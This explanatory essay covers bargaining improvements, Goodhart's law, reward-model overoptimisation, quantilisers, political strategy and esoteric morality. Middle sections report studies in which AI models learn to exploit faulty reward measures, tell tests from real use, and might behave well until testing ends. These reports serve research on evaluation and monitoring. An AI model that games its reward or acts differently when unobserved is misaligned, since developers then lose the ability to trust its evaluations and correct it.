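Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. In another example, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two sides bargain exactly as before but agree that if talks fail, they will honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

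The parties don't have to agree on what is fair or on who would have won. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show why this helps using the game of Chicken, where each player can dare or swerve. If each player expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a compromise, but both can accept a replacement game in which every outcome is at least as good for each of them as the one it replaces.

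| Outcome | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the replacement game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic choice as before. The extra value comes from an option the second player would never normally take, which is to concede outright and get nothing while the first player gets 8. That total of 8 is higher than in any other outcome, so the players can commit to using this option and sharing the proceeds. For example, if the first player dares and the second swerves in the replacement game, the second concedes in reality and the first pays it 3.

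In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting players pay each other made such improvements substantially more common and larger than earlier methods did. The argument assumes that people will play the replacement game just as they would have played the original. That is reasonable if the payoffs capture everything the players care about, but less safe if the payoffs are only money. The laboratory experiments on delegation suggested that people also mind earning less than a rival, and the replacement narrows the gap between winner and loser, so people may play it differently.

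Even when an improvement would benefit everyone, each party must want to take part. A party might worry that others will demand more once conflict becomes less harmful, much as insured drivers may take less care. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni and colleagues, studies agents that bargain through programs that can read one another. An agent can use its program to keep its original demands but propose a better outcome if the agents' demands clash. Under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each agent prefers to use such a program, and none ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything.

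The Center on Long-Term Risk considers those assumptions the main unresolved issue. It wants to know whether the result holds when one side commits first, and how well each side must be able to check what the other would have done in different circumstances. It is also building tests of whether AI models recommend hasty commitments that would rule out these improvements later. Its researchers have found that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject but are useful for some tasks.

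Timing may matter most for surrogate goals. An owner who knows that a failed threat won't hurt him might instruct his agent to bargain more aggressively, which would give the other side good reason to ignore the surrogate goal and threaten what he really cares about. The Center therefore thinks that an AI system may need its surrogate goal before anyone decides what else it will commit to. A developer could accidentally prevent an AI from adopting one, for instance with a strict rule that it must never change its values without human approval, if no human can be reached when the threat arrives.

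## How to tell whether a push is backfiring

A campaign group that pushes harder and wins less can't see what a gentler campaign would have won. Its push may have backfired, but bad luck, diminishing returns, opposition that was growing anyway or a shortage of easy cases could produce the same results. Each check below, taken in order, rules out one of these other explanations.

| Check | What it rules out |
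|---|---|
| Keep a second measure that earns nobody a reward | Noise in the rewarded measure |
| Vary the pressure | Diminishing returns |
| Compare the timing with a place where nobody pushed | Opposition that was growing anyway |
| Look for new opponents and new tactics | A shortage of easy cases |

### A measure that earns nobody a reward

For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars met American emissions limits in the laboratory because their software fully activated the pollution controls only during tests. The deception came to light after researchers measured the exhaust on ordinary roads.

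A second measure also helps to rule out noise, because luck in a rewarded score can exaggerate progress towards the goal but can't lower a separate measure. Suppose a school's rewarded reading scores rise by 10 points, while an unrewarded test of the same pupils rises by 5. Lucky errors in the first test might explain the gap. If the unrewarded test falls by 5 instead, and enough pupils took it, luck doesn't explain the fall.

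In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) built such a measure into a trial in Chile, where inspectors were auditing vendors who sold illegal fish. The researchers sent mystery shoppers to the vendors every day. A vendor can hide the fish from an inspector, but he has to offer it to customers to sell it.

Someone outside the programme should control the second measure. *Reforms as experiments* (Campbell, 1969) observes that most administrators prefer evaluations whose results they can control, because a published failure is politically damaging.

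### Several levels of pressure

If a harder push achieves less of the goal than a gentler one, and luck can't explain the difference, diminishing returns alone can't explain it either.

The effect of a small change in pressure may be impossible to detect. In the rat bounty example with a strong response, a bounty of one cent a tail removed 800 rats a week and two cents removed 700. If each figure had a standard error of 200, the city couldn't tell which bounty worked better. It would need about 32 times as many counts for the gap of 100 to reach twice its own standard error. Detecting the far worse result at three cents would take many fewer counts.

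In the Chilean trial, inspections were less effective when they were frequent or predictable. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, says frequent monitoring "backfires" because vendors learn faster and cheat more effectively. A consumer information campaign was two-thirds as effective as the best inspection scheme, and the government chose to expand the campaign instead.

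### A curve with a measured peak

AI research has documented unusually fully what happens as pressure on a proxy rises. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a proxy for human judgement that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested how hard a developer can optimise for this proxy before the answers get worse. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of the results.

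In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means more pressure. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the answers from the model's usual ones. Their distance, d, is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n selection,

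d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n),

where log is the natural logarithm. The gold score, which starts at zero, followed the formula

R = d(α − βd).

Here α is how quickly the answers improve at first, and β is how quickly further pressure erodes the improvement. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at d = 2.

| Answers to choose from, n | Distance, d | Gold score, R |
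|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gain is three-quarters of its maximum at both half and one and a half times the distance to the peak, so the developer can't tell from a single reading of 0.75 which side of the peak it falls on. The curve is also so flat near the top that going from 147 answers to 1,000 reduces the gain by only 5 per cent, a drop that noise in the measurements could easily hide.

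If the formula holds, a developer can predict the peak before reaching it, because R/d equals α − βd, which is a straight line in d. In the example, R/d is 0.875 at d = 0.5 and 0.75 at d = 1, and the line through those two points puts the peak at d = 2. Gao and colleagues tested their formula similarly. They chose it using data for n up to 1,000, then found that it predicted the gold scores well up to n = 60,000.

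These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, which are now very old. Gao and colleagues thought the eventual fall came mainly from answers unlike those the proxy had learnt from. They did not expect adversarial effects to appear in their results, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy. They warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could do so.

Later work on selection supports the general shape. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n, the true score either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a much larger gold model and found that the height of the peak grows roughly with the square root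 of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 40 per cent.

Organised opposition to a campaign may not follow such a curve. In the earlier model of a dormant opponent, the policy changed direction twice, and the first change could not have been predicted from readings taken before it.

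AI models can also start cheating abruptly. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learnt to exploit a faulty measure without help. The researchers then trained the others on examples that included some cheating. Most began to exploit the measure within 100 steps of further training. Two reached cheating rates of 80 to 90 per cent, while another of similar size hardly cheated.

Greater capability doesn't have a consistent effect either. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites one study in which more capable agents often got higher proxy scores and lower true scores, and another in which a larger language model suffered less from over-optimisation than a smaller one.

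### A place where nobody pushed

Connecticut had 324 road deaths in 1955, an unusually high number, and its governor responded by cracking down on speeding. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956, and he credited the policy. But a more ordinary year tends to follow an unusually bad one whatever the government does. In *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment*, Glass (1968) therefore compared Connecticut's figures with those of four nearby states.

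The same effect can make a useful push look like a failure. A sales manager who raises targets after a record month will probably see sales fall the next month, even if the new targets help.

Comparing places with and without the push also helps to show whether opposition was growing anyway. If support for a policy falls by 6 points where a group campaigned and by 5 points in similar places where it didn't, the campaign probably accounts for about 1 point of the fall. It also helps to check when the opposition began, because opponents may have been active before the push, a possibility raised in both the climate and the gay rights studies.

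Actors tend to push hardest where things are already going badly, which makes their efforts look harmful. Choosing the places by lottery avoids this. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India* describes a trial in which researchers randomly chose 123 of 183 police stations in Rajasthan to run checkpoints for drunk drivers. The other 60 got no new instructions or resources.

Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, report that rotating checkpoints among three locations reduced night-time accidents by 17 per cent and night-time deaths by 25 per cent. Checkpoints that stayed in the best single location had no significant effect. A police force that tried only fixed checkpoints might have concluded that enforcement doesn't work.

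Comparing places under pressure with places that aren't can mislead if the response spreads to both. Suppose a campaign in five American states provokes a national group to organise in all fifty. Support might fall everywhere, so comparing the five states with the rest would hide the harm. Displacement can also distort the comparison. If illegal fish sales move from an inspected market to an uninspected one, the inspections will look more effective than they are.

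### New opponents and new tactics

A push can get weaker results over time because the easiest cases respond first. Suppose a tax office writes to 1,000 people who owe money, and 600 pay. It sends a harsher letter to the other 400, and only 40 pay. The response rate has dropped from 60 to 10 per cent, but the harsher letter may not have made anyone more stubborn, because the people most willing to pay had already paid.

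If the letter provoked resistance, some debtors should have started doing things they didn't do before, such as moving money into relatives' accounts. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak recorded the steps fish vendors took to avoid fines, and found that these spread over time as their model of learning predicted. Banerjee and colleagues found clear evidence that drivers learnt about the checkpoints and changed their behaviour.

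New opponents are easiest to attribute to a push when they say why they organised. Public First, for example, said it organised to counter the AI industry's election spending. A lack of visible opponents is weaker evidence that a push has created none, because people who evade a rule have good reason to hide how they do it.

### When error alone lowers the goal

Even a true fall in the goal doesn't prove that anyone is resisting. Suppose half the candidates for a job are worth 1 to the employer and half are worth 0. Each candidate's score is their worth plus a random error of at least 1, and the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³. This error has a heavy tail, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve.

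| Score required | Candidates who reach it | Average worth of those who do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 56% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.77 |
| 5 | 1.2% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 0.58 |

A stricter requirement helps at first and then does harm, even though no candidate has changed their behaviour in response. To reach a score of 10, a good candidate needs an error of at least 9 and a poor one needs an error of at least 10, which is nearly as likely. The poor candidates who pass even score higher on average, 15 compared with 14.5, because a heavy-tailed error that exceeds a higher threshold tends to exceed it by more.

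*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a strong form of Goodhart's law, in which selecting harder on the measure harms the goal, from a weak form, in which further selection is useless. It proves that if the error (the difference between the measure and the goal) has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the measure and the goal can move in opposite directions among the top scorers. If the error and the goal both follow bell curves, the link between the measure and the goal weakens very slowly as selection increases, and the goal keeps rising.

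As a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that even a measure with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal may not justify selecting fewer than about half the candidates. To select the top 1 per cent safely, the correlation would have to be about 0.99995. These thresholds come from particular distributions and aren't a general rule. In one of their examples, where the goal is also heavy-tailed, the harm starts only when about one candidate in four million is selected.

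If the size of the error in a measure has nothing to do with the goal, a better candidate is never less likely to pass than a worse one, so the selected group can't be worse on average than a group chosen at random. If the goal falls below the level it would have had with no selection, this kind of error can't be the explanation.

There still might not be an opponent, because the measure's errors can depend on the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which the errors tend to be largest for the worst options, so selecting on the measure drives the goal towards its minimum even though nobody in the model adapts to the measure. An actor needs evidence that somebody changed their behaviour before blaming an opponent.

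Actors can check their own scores for heavy tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) did this for two reward models by plotting the scores of tens of thousands of texts and searching for texts with extreme scores. The results mostly suggested light tails, although one plot was ambiguous. If a few scores are far above the rest, those cases are a good place to start checking by hand.

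### Opponents who wait

Good results at low pressure may be a poor guide to results at high pressure. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that the four kinds of Goodhart failure tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, with the adversarial kind last. One reason is that adversaries prefer to wait until testing is over before manipulating a measure. Another is that a search for good solutions must be quite powerful before it produces adversaries of its own. Dealing with noise in a measure may therefore solve only the first problem to appear.

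Suppose a city tries out 100 building contractors on small jobs. Eighty are honest, ten cheat on every job, and ten cheat only on large ones. Those who cheat on every job pass a trial half the time, and everyone else passes 95 per cent of the time. After one trial, the share of cheats among those who passed has fallen from 20 to 16 per cent. More trials will remove those who cheat on every job, but the share will never fall below 11 per cent, because those who cheat only on large jobs do as well in the trials as honest contractors.

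Waiting works only for an opponent who can tell a test from real use, and AI models are getting better at this. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Among closed models, the newest in each family did best.

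A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models, only five of which had a compliance gap of more than 1 per cent between the conditions. The test results would therefore have been a fair guide for most of those models.

Developers can also look for signs that a model has noticed a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentioned being tested during safety evaluations and during real use. The rates were similar except in tests of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Similar rates suggest that the tests look realistic, but the report acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

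### What monitoring can still achieve

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers can't predict the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful. That point depends on the tails of the error distribution, which nobody can calculate without a formal statement of the goal, and no such statement exists for human preferences. They therefore want a firm limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. Developers could, for instance, stop training early enough to leave a safety margin.

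The formula from Gao and colleagues can predict a peak from readings taken at lower pressure, but only if the developer has a gold score and nothing new happens at higher pressure. Patient opponents break the second condition. Maier and colleagues are therefore probably right about capable AI systems with goals that are hard to measure, but their claim is too strong for cases like road safety, where the police can count deaths and compare several levels of enforcement. They also consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default, but the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined mostly lacked the heavy tails it would require.

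Stopping early can also sacrifice a lot of reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a stopping rule that prevented a fall in the true reward in every experiment, but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Under the best-of-n formula, stopping at 80 per cent of the distance to the peak would lose only 4 per cent of the gain, but the developer would have to know where the peak was.

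Even if nobody can predict the turning point, monitoring can limit how far an actor goes past it. Suppose a company raises a bonus every month. If its unrewarded measure takes a month to produce results, the company will make one more increase before it learns that the last one did harm. If the results take a year, it will make twelve. It can avoid this by waiting for the results of each increase before making the next.

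Some warning signs appear before the harm does. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that AI models became better at predicting how an evaluator would score them, and then at reasoning about exploits, before they began to cheat regularly. Models that scored highly on these abilities while still rarely cheating went on to cheat often, so the scores gave an earlier warning than the rate of cheating did. Among people, a similar sign might be staff who start asking exactly how auditors choose which cases to check.

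Because opponents may wait for testing to end, the checks have to continue at full pressure and at unpredictable times. They help most when the actor can reverse the harm. A city can lower its bounty as soon as a count of live rats goes up, but a campaign can't rely on an organised opponent to disband.

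## Deciding how hard and how openly to push

An actor that expects more pressure to backfire can push less hard, push where nobody is pushing back, carry on through a loss in the hope of a later gain, say less about what it wants, or change what it wants. None of these options is safe in every case, and an actor can combine them.

### Picking a good option instead of the best one

One way to limit pressure is to stop insisting on the highest-scoring option. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this idea into an exact rule, the quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. A quantiliser starts from a range of options that the actor has reason to trust, such as what a sensible person might do. It ranks them by the proxy and picks one at random from, say, the top 10 or 1 per cent.

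Suppose a charity's staff have written 1,000 appeal letters, and a formula predicts how much each would raise. The predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 100. One letter contains a false claim that would cost the charity 1,000 in lost trust, but nobody knows which one. In the worst case, that letter has the highest prediction, which is plausible if the false claim makes it persuasive.

| Letters the charity picks from | Average predicted gain | Average hidden loss in the worst case | Result |
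|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| Top 10% | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| Top 1% | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |
| Top letter only | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

The best choice here is to pick from the top 14 per cent, which gives about 86. In general, if the proxy overrates the trusted options by c on average, it overrates the top fraction f by at most c/f on average. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an actor can choose the largest average error it will accept, r, and set f to c/r. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same cap on hidden losses does better.

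The random draw is essential because, as *When to use quantilization* notes, an agent that maximises its score minus a penalty for unusual actions can still settle on one fixed action, which may be the disastrous one. The post also gives two cases where quantilising is the wrong choice. If hidden losses can't be large, the actor may as well pick the top option. If the trusted options include large hidden benefits as well as large hidden losses, the two can cancel out on average while the top tenth contains only the losses. In that case, only copying the usual mix guarantees that the actor does no worse than usual.

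Another difficulty is that other people often react to a series of actions rather than a single one. MIRI says that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose one in ten of the charity's letters attacks a local politician, who ignores one attack but organises against the charity after three in a row. If staff picked three letters at random, all three would be attacks only once in 1,000 times. But if the attacking letters are also the top-scoring tenth, a quantiliser that picks from that tenth will send only attacks, so he will always organise against the charity.

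Demski and Garrabrant raise the more basic problem that somebody has to find the trusted options and estimate their average error. They also compare the level of risk to a knob. Turning it up seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning, so a manager who wants better results will be tempted to keep turning it up.

### Some pressure can beat both none and full

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an AI agent that understands its surroundings very well and maximises a reward that depends only on outcomes. The reward is imperfect because the designer can supply only limited information about what she wants. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, fully optimising this reward does worse than acting at random, unless the reward contains an impractically large amount of information. Random behaviour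 is useless but fairly safe, because causing a catastrophe takes skill.

They then prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However small the designer's information budget, some reward within that budget, optimised with some limited amount of pressure, λ, will beat acting with no information. The only condition is that some of the plans that look equally good to an agent with no information may turn out better than others.

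In their formula, the agent first gives each of these plans the same chance. Pressure then multiplies each chance by e^(λ × score), and the agent rescales the chances to add up to one. For example, the agent might have 1,000 plans, of which 899 are worth nothing and score 0, 100 are worth 1 and score 1, and one is a disaster worth −10 that scores 2.

| Pressure, λ | Average result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 |
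| 1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | −0.61 |
| 5 | −5.4 |
| No limit | −10 |

The theorem proves that a suitable reward and level of pressure exist, but gives no method for finding them. If a reward favours the wrong plans from the start, applying it gently doesn't help. The proof of catastrophe assumes that the agent can learn little about the value of one outcome from the value of another, except within groups of similar outcomes. Human preferences may be more regular than that. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that restraint also limits how much good an AI can do. For example, an agent that stays close to ordinary behaviour probably won't discover a cure for cancer.

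### When a measure leaves something out

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks when it is harmful to maximise a proxy that covers only some of what matters. In one of his examples, people care equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources restrict them to combinations where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The best they can do is about 3.32 of each, a total of 6.64. If they measure only happiness and maximise it, they get 4.25 of happiness and no beauty.

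Their final total of 4.25 is a loss if they started with 3 of each (a total of 6), but a slight gain if they started with 2 of each (a total of 4).

Neth draws two conditions from such cases. The first, Minimal Balance, is that the best possible outcome always includes more than the minimum of at least one unmeasured thing. If it holds, maximising the proxy can't produce the best outcome, though it may still improve on today. The second, Actual Balance, is that people already have more than the minimum of some unmeasured thing, and losing all of it would leave them worse off than today, whatever they gained in return. If it holds, maximising the proxy eventually does more harm than leaving things alone.

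An organisation can apply this test before it sets a target. For example, a university department that rewards the number of papers can ask whether it would accept papers of no significance if there were enough of them. If not, it should expect the target to do harm eventually. The same arithmetic shows how much a fuller measure is worth. In the happiness example, people who would otherwise maximise happiness alone should accept a loss of up to about 2.4 to maximise the true total instead.

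These results concern the long run, and Neth leaves strategic interaction out of the model. He suggests "chill optimization": pursuing a proxy only while things are getting better, then stopping to look for a better one. The actor must know whether things are getting better, but Neth admits that opponents or unrelated events could make things worse even while the proxy is helping.

Restraint also does little for an actor whose opponents have already organised, as the earlier campaign model showed.

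### Pulling the rope sideways

In *Policy Tug-O-War*, the economist Robin Hanson compares politics to a tug-of-war. Policy can be changed in thousands of ways, but most debate is about a few, such as whether taxes should be higher or lower. Hanson cites the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that a single dimension explains 85 per cent of the variation in votes in the US Congress. He advises people who want to improve policy to pull the rope sideways. Someone interested in tax could leave the overall rate and the share paid by the rich as they are, and ask whether this year's tax should depend on last year's income.

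Few people will resist such a proposal, and because few will have thought about it, there is a better chance of finding a real improvement. On the main question, Hanson says people should have little confidence that they know better than everyone else which way to pull.

McMurray (2025), in *The Invisible Hand of Politics*, gives a model that shows how large the difference in effort can be. Each citizen has an ideal policy and pulls towards it until more effort would cost more than it gains. With n citizens, a starting policy of x₀ and an average ideal of m, the policy ends at

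(x₀ + nm)/(n + 1),

and each citizen's effort equals the distance between that policy and their ideal. Suppose the policy starts at 0, and 50 citizens want it at 10 while another 50 want it at −10. Everyone makes an effort of 10 and nothing moves. If one more person joins who wants 10, she makes an effort of 9.9 and moves the policy by 0.1. On a question that nobody else cares about, an effort of 5 would move it by 5.

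McMurray also finds that if political action becomes easier for everybody, people put more effort into it and the policy stays the same. A new tool for organising petitions may therefore help its first users, but once both sides use it, both may do more work without changing the policy.

Hanson admits that sideways proposals struggle to win support or attention. People try to work out which side a proposal is on, and if they can't, they suspect its author of disloyalty. An issue may also be uncontested only because the people who would oppose a change have had no reason to organise yet.

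The more serious objection is that the contested questions may matter most. *Politics is an EA blindspot* makes this case to effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. It argues that avoiding party politics hurts them more than they realise, because the US government affects nearly everything they work on and they rarely discuss it in public. It still recommends that most of them stay nonpartisan.

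Commenters on the post disagreed about what political action could achieve. One had estimated before the 2024 presidential election that American foreign aid would be about $16 billion higher over a full term under Kamala Harris than under Donald Trump. Another doubted that the whole movement could have changed the result and thought trying would have antagonised Trump.

Both replies could be right. If a $10 million campaign raised a candidate's chance of winning by one in a thousand, it would add $16 million to expected aid. But if the rival still won about half the time and responded to the campaign by cutting aid by an extra $32 million, the expected gain would disappear, even though that cut is only 0.2 per cent of the amount at stake. When the direct effect is a tiny chance of something very large, even a mild reaction can cancel it.

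An actor can take a position on a contested question without joining a side. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Being Nonpartisan* warns that a cause caught up in a culture war invites backlash and loses potential supporters. The essay recommends against identifying with a political tribe, but not against taking strong positions.

### Pushing through a loss

Sometimes the best plan makes things worse at first, as the temporary ban on conventional cars did in the earlier model. The case for continuing despite early losses is strongest when the actor can explain why they will end, for instance because people will learn new habits or a new industry will cut its costs.

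The gain also has to arrive before opponents can stop it. A reform might cost 10 a year for three years and then bring in 20 a year for seven. The table shows how its expected value depends on the chance, at the end of each year, that opponents reverse it.

| Yearly chance of reversal | Expected value over ten years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 110 |
| 10% | 49 |
| 20% | 16 |
| 30% | −1 |

With a 30 per cent chance of reversal, raising the later gain by a quarter would lift the expected value to only 4, while ending the loss a year earlier would lift it to 14. Germany's heating law shows the danger of slow results, since heat pumps first outsold gas boilers around the time a new government was promising to abolish the law.

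With this option, a push that will work later looks just like one that is failing, because each bad month is consistent with a gain that is still to come. An actor can protect itself by writing down in advance how long the loss should last and what should have improved by then. But opponents who learn that it will give up after a bad year have a reason to make the year bad. A binding promise to continue removes that reason, though it also prevents the actor from stopping if the plan was wrong.

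### Saying less about the aim

People can't organise against an aim or use it as leverage if they don't know about it. A buyer who loves a house is better off not telling the seller, and keeping a measure secret can protect it from gaming for the same reason.

Secrecy protects a campaign only until someone reveals its aim. Suppose an open campaign would achieve 70 units of value, while a secret one would achieve 100 if nobody found out and 20 if somebody did. Secrecy is then worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 37.5 per cent. If each person who knows the aim has a 3 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance of exposure is 26 per cent with ten people and 46 per cent with twenty. Secrecy might therefore be a reasonable risk for a small team, but it isn't for a mass movement.

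Secrecy also makes cooperation harder. Supporters who don't know the real aim can't judge which actions serve it, and possible allies never learn that they have a reason to help. Secrecy rules out deterrence too, since opponents can't see the commitment that would deter them.

If a government hides what a policy is for, voters can't decide whether they want it, and if the secret never leaks, they never get to decide. Hiding only the details doesn't have this problem. A police force can keep the dates of its roadside checks secret while telling everyone that it wants to stop drunk driving. Voters can still judge the aim, and they can judge the checks by their results.

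### Changing the aim

If others respond to what an actor wants, it may do better by wanting something else, as surrogate goals and sales bonuses illustrate. This raises the question of whether the original aim was flawed. Parfit (1984) examines this question in *Reasons and Persons* for theories about how people should live and act.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished two ways a theory can be self-defeating. It is directly self-defeating if people who successfully follow it achieve its aims less well than they otherwise would. It is indirectly self-defeating if being motivated by its aims makes people achieve them less well.

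*Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (Parfit, 1979) uses parents' duties to illustrate direct self-defeat. In its example, each of two parents can give either a benefit of 1 to her own child or a benefit of 2 to the other's. If both put their own child first, as most people think they should, each child gets 1. Doing their duty leaves both children worse off, because each child would have got 2 if both parents had helped the other's child. A theory that gives everyone the same aim, such as doing the most good overall, avoids this problem, because each parent should then help the other's child.

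Parfit's main example of indirect self-defeat is the Self-interest Theory, according to which each person's ultimate aim is for his own life to go as well as possible. He imagines a driver whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. A stranger stops, and the driver offers a large reward for a lift home, to be paid on arrival. But the driver never does anything he believes will be worse for him, and he can't lie convincingly. Both know that once he is home, paying will be worse for him than not paying, so the stranger leaves him there for the night. The driver would have been better off as someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him.

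This sort of failure can happen without another person. Parfit also describes Kate, a writer who wants above all to make her books as good as possible. She works so hard that she is sometimes exhausted and depressed, but if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her and she would be less happy overall.

### A drug that makes threats useless

A darker example is based on an idea in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*. A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him calling the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber demands the gold in the safe within five minutes, or he will start shooting the man's children. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may still kill the whole family, because they could describe his car. If the man refuses, the robber may shoot one child to show that he is serious.

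The man drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He says he loves his children and so asks the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he begs for more. Threats can no longer make him open the safe, and in this state he is unlikely to note down the robber's number plate. The robber's best option is to run. The man might hurt himself or his children, but that risk is smaller than the one he faced before.

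Parfit concludes that taking the drug was rational, although what the man did under its influence was not. He therefore rejects the principle that acting on a motive can't be irrational if it is rational to acquire that motive and irrational to lose it.

For the same reason, Parfit thinks indirect self-defeat does not show a theory to be false. The Self-interest Theory gives each person only one aim, that his life go well. It doesn't require him to think about his own interests all the time, and if doing so makes his life worse, the theory implies that he should change his motives if he can. If he fails to change them, he suffers because he did not follow the theory. Parfit compares him to a patient who dies after refusing his doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate, where the death is no reason to criticise the doctor.

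Some people might be unable to change without first giving up their belief in the theory. Parfit argues that they then have a self-interested reason to believe something else. The belief would be harmful to them, but that isn't evidence that it is untrue. *Bombs and Coconuts* (Parfit, 2001) later makes a similar point against the view that an act is rational whenever it comes from a disposition that was worth having. Someone may gain by becoming a person who ignores threats, because most threateners will then leave him alone. If one threatens him anyway and will clearly carry out the threat, ignoring it can still be a disastrous mistake.

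This seems right. A campaigner who finds that pursuing an aim openly provokes resistance has learnt something about methods, and perhaps about which motives to cultivate, but not that the aim was wrong.

However, few people can change their motives at will, and doing so is risky because most changes last longer than the effects of Parfit's drug. A charity that appoints a tough director to deal with a hostile government may still have him when the government changes. An actor who sincerely adopts a new aim may also no longer want to change back.

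### A morality that works better in secret

If people sometimes do better by not believing a true theory, its believers may have a reason to keep it from them. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick accepted this about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Breaking a useful rule might do good if kept secret but harm if others copy it. A doctor's comforting lie might help one frightened patient, but if patients learnt that doctors tell such lies, they would stop believing good news. Sidgwick thought a utilitarian might therefore reasonably want most people to reject some of his conclusions. He added that the doctrine permitting this secrecy should itself be kept fairly secret.

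Philosophers call such a view esoteric morality. *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* (Cholbi, 2020) defines a moral theory as esoteric if its truth would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it. *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism* (Voiron and Puumala, 2025) applies the idea to climate change. If one person's emissions make no difference, they seem permissible under a theory that judges each act by its consequences, but everybody reasoning that way could do great harm.

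In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick by arguing that if consequences decide what is right, it will sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend in public. The argument is hard to fault, since publicity can change an act's consequences. Brad Hooker notes in *Publicity in morality* that de Lazari-Radek and Singer also accept that there are strong reasons for transparency in most circumstances.

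Bernard Williams objected to the social arrangement that the doctrine suggests, in which a small elite would manage everyone else through beliefs that the elite did not share. He called it "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. John Rawls's objection comes from his theory of justice, which holds that people must choose the principles for their shared institutions on the understanding that everyone will know them. Citizens can't have agreed to live under a principle that works only while they are ignorant of it.

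Rawls's argument is strongest against governments, which make rules that people can't escape, and weaker against someone who secretly makes an exception. Williams's argument can apply to any group that thinks it knows better than the public. A consequentialist could reply that secrecy would still be right if it did enough good. But a group that keeps its reasons secret misses criticism that might show it was mistaken, so it should be less confident that it is doing good.

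Defending secrecy, even in principle, can make people trust you less. Peter Singer once argued for very demanding levels of giving and later promoted a rough target of 10 per cent of income. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan suspects that Singer still believes in the higher standard and conceals it to avoid alienating people. He takes Singer's defence of esoteric morality, which allows useful concealment, as strong confirmation. Caplan is guessing at Singer's motives, but anyone who has defended useful concealment will find such a guess hard to disprove.

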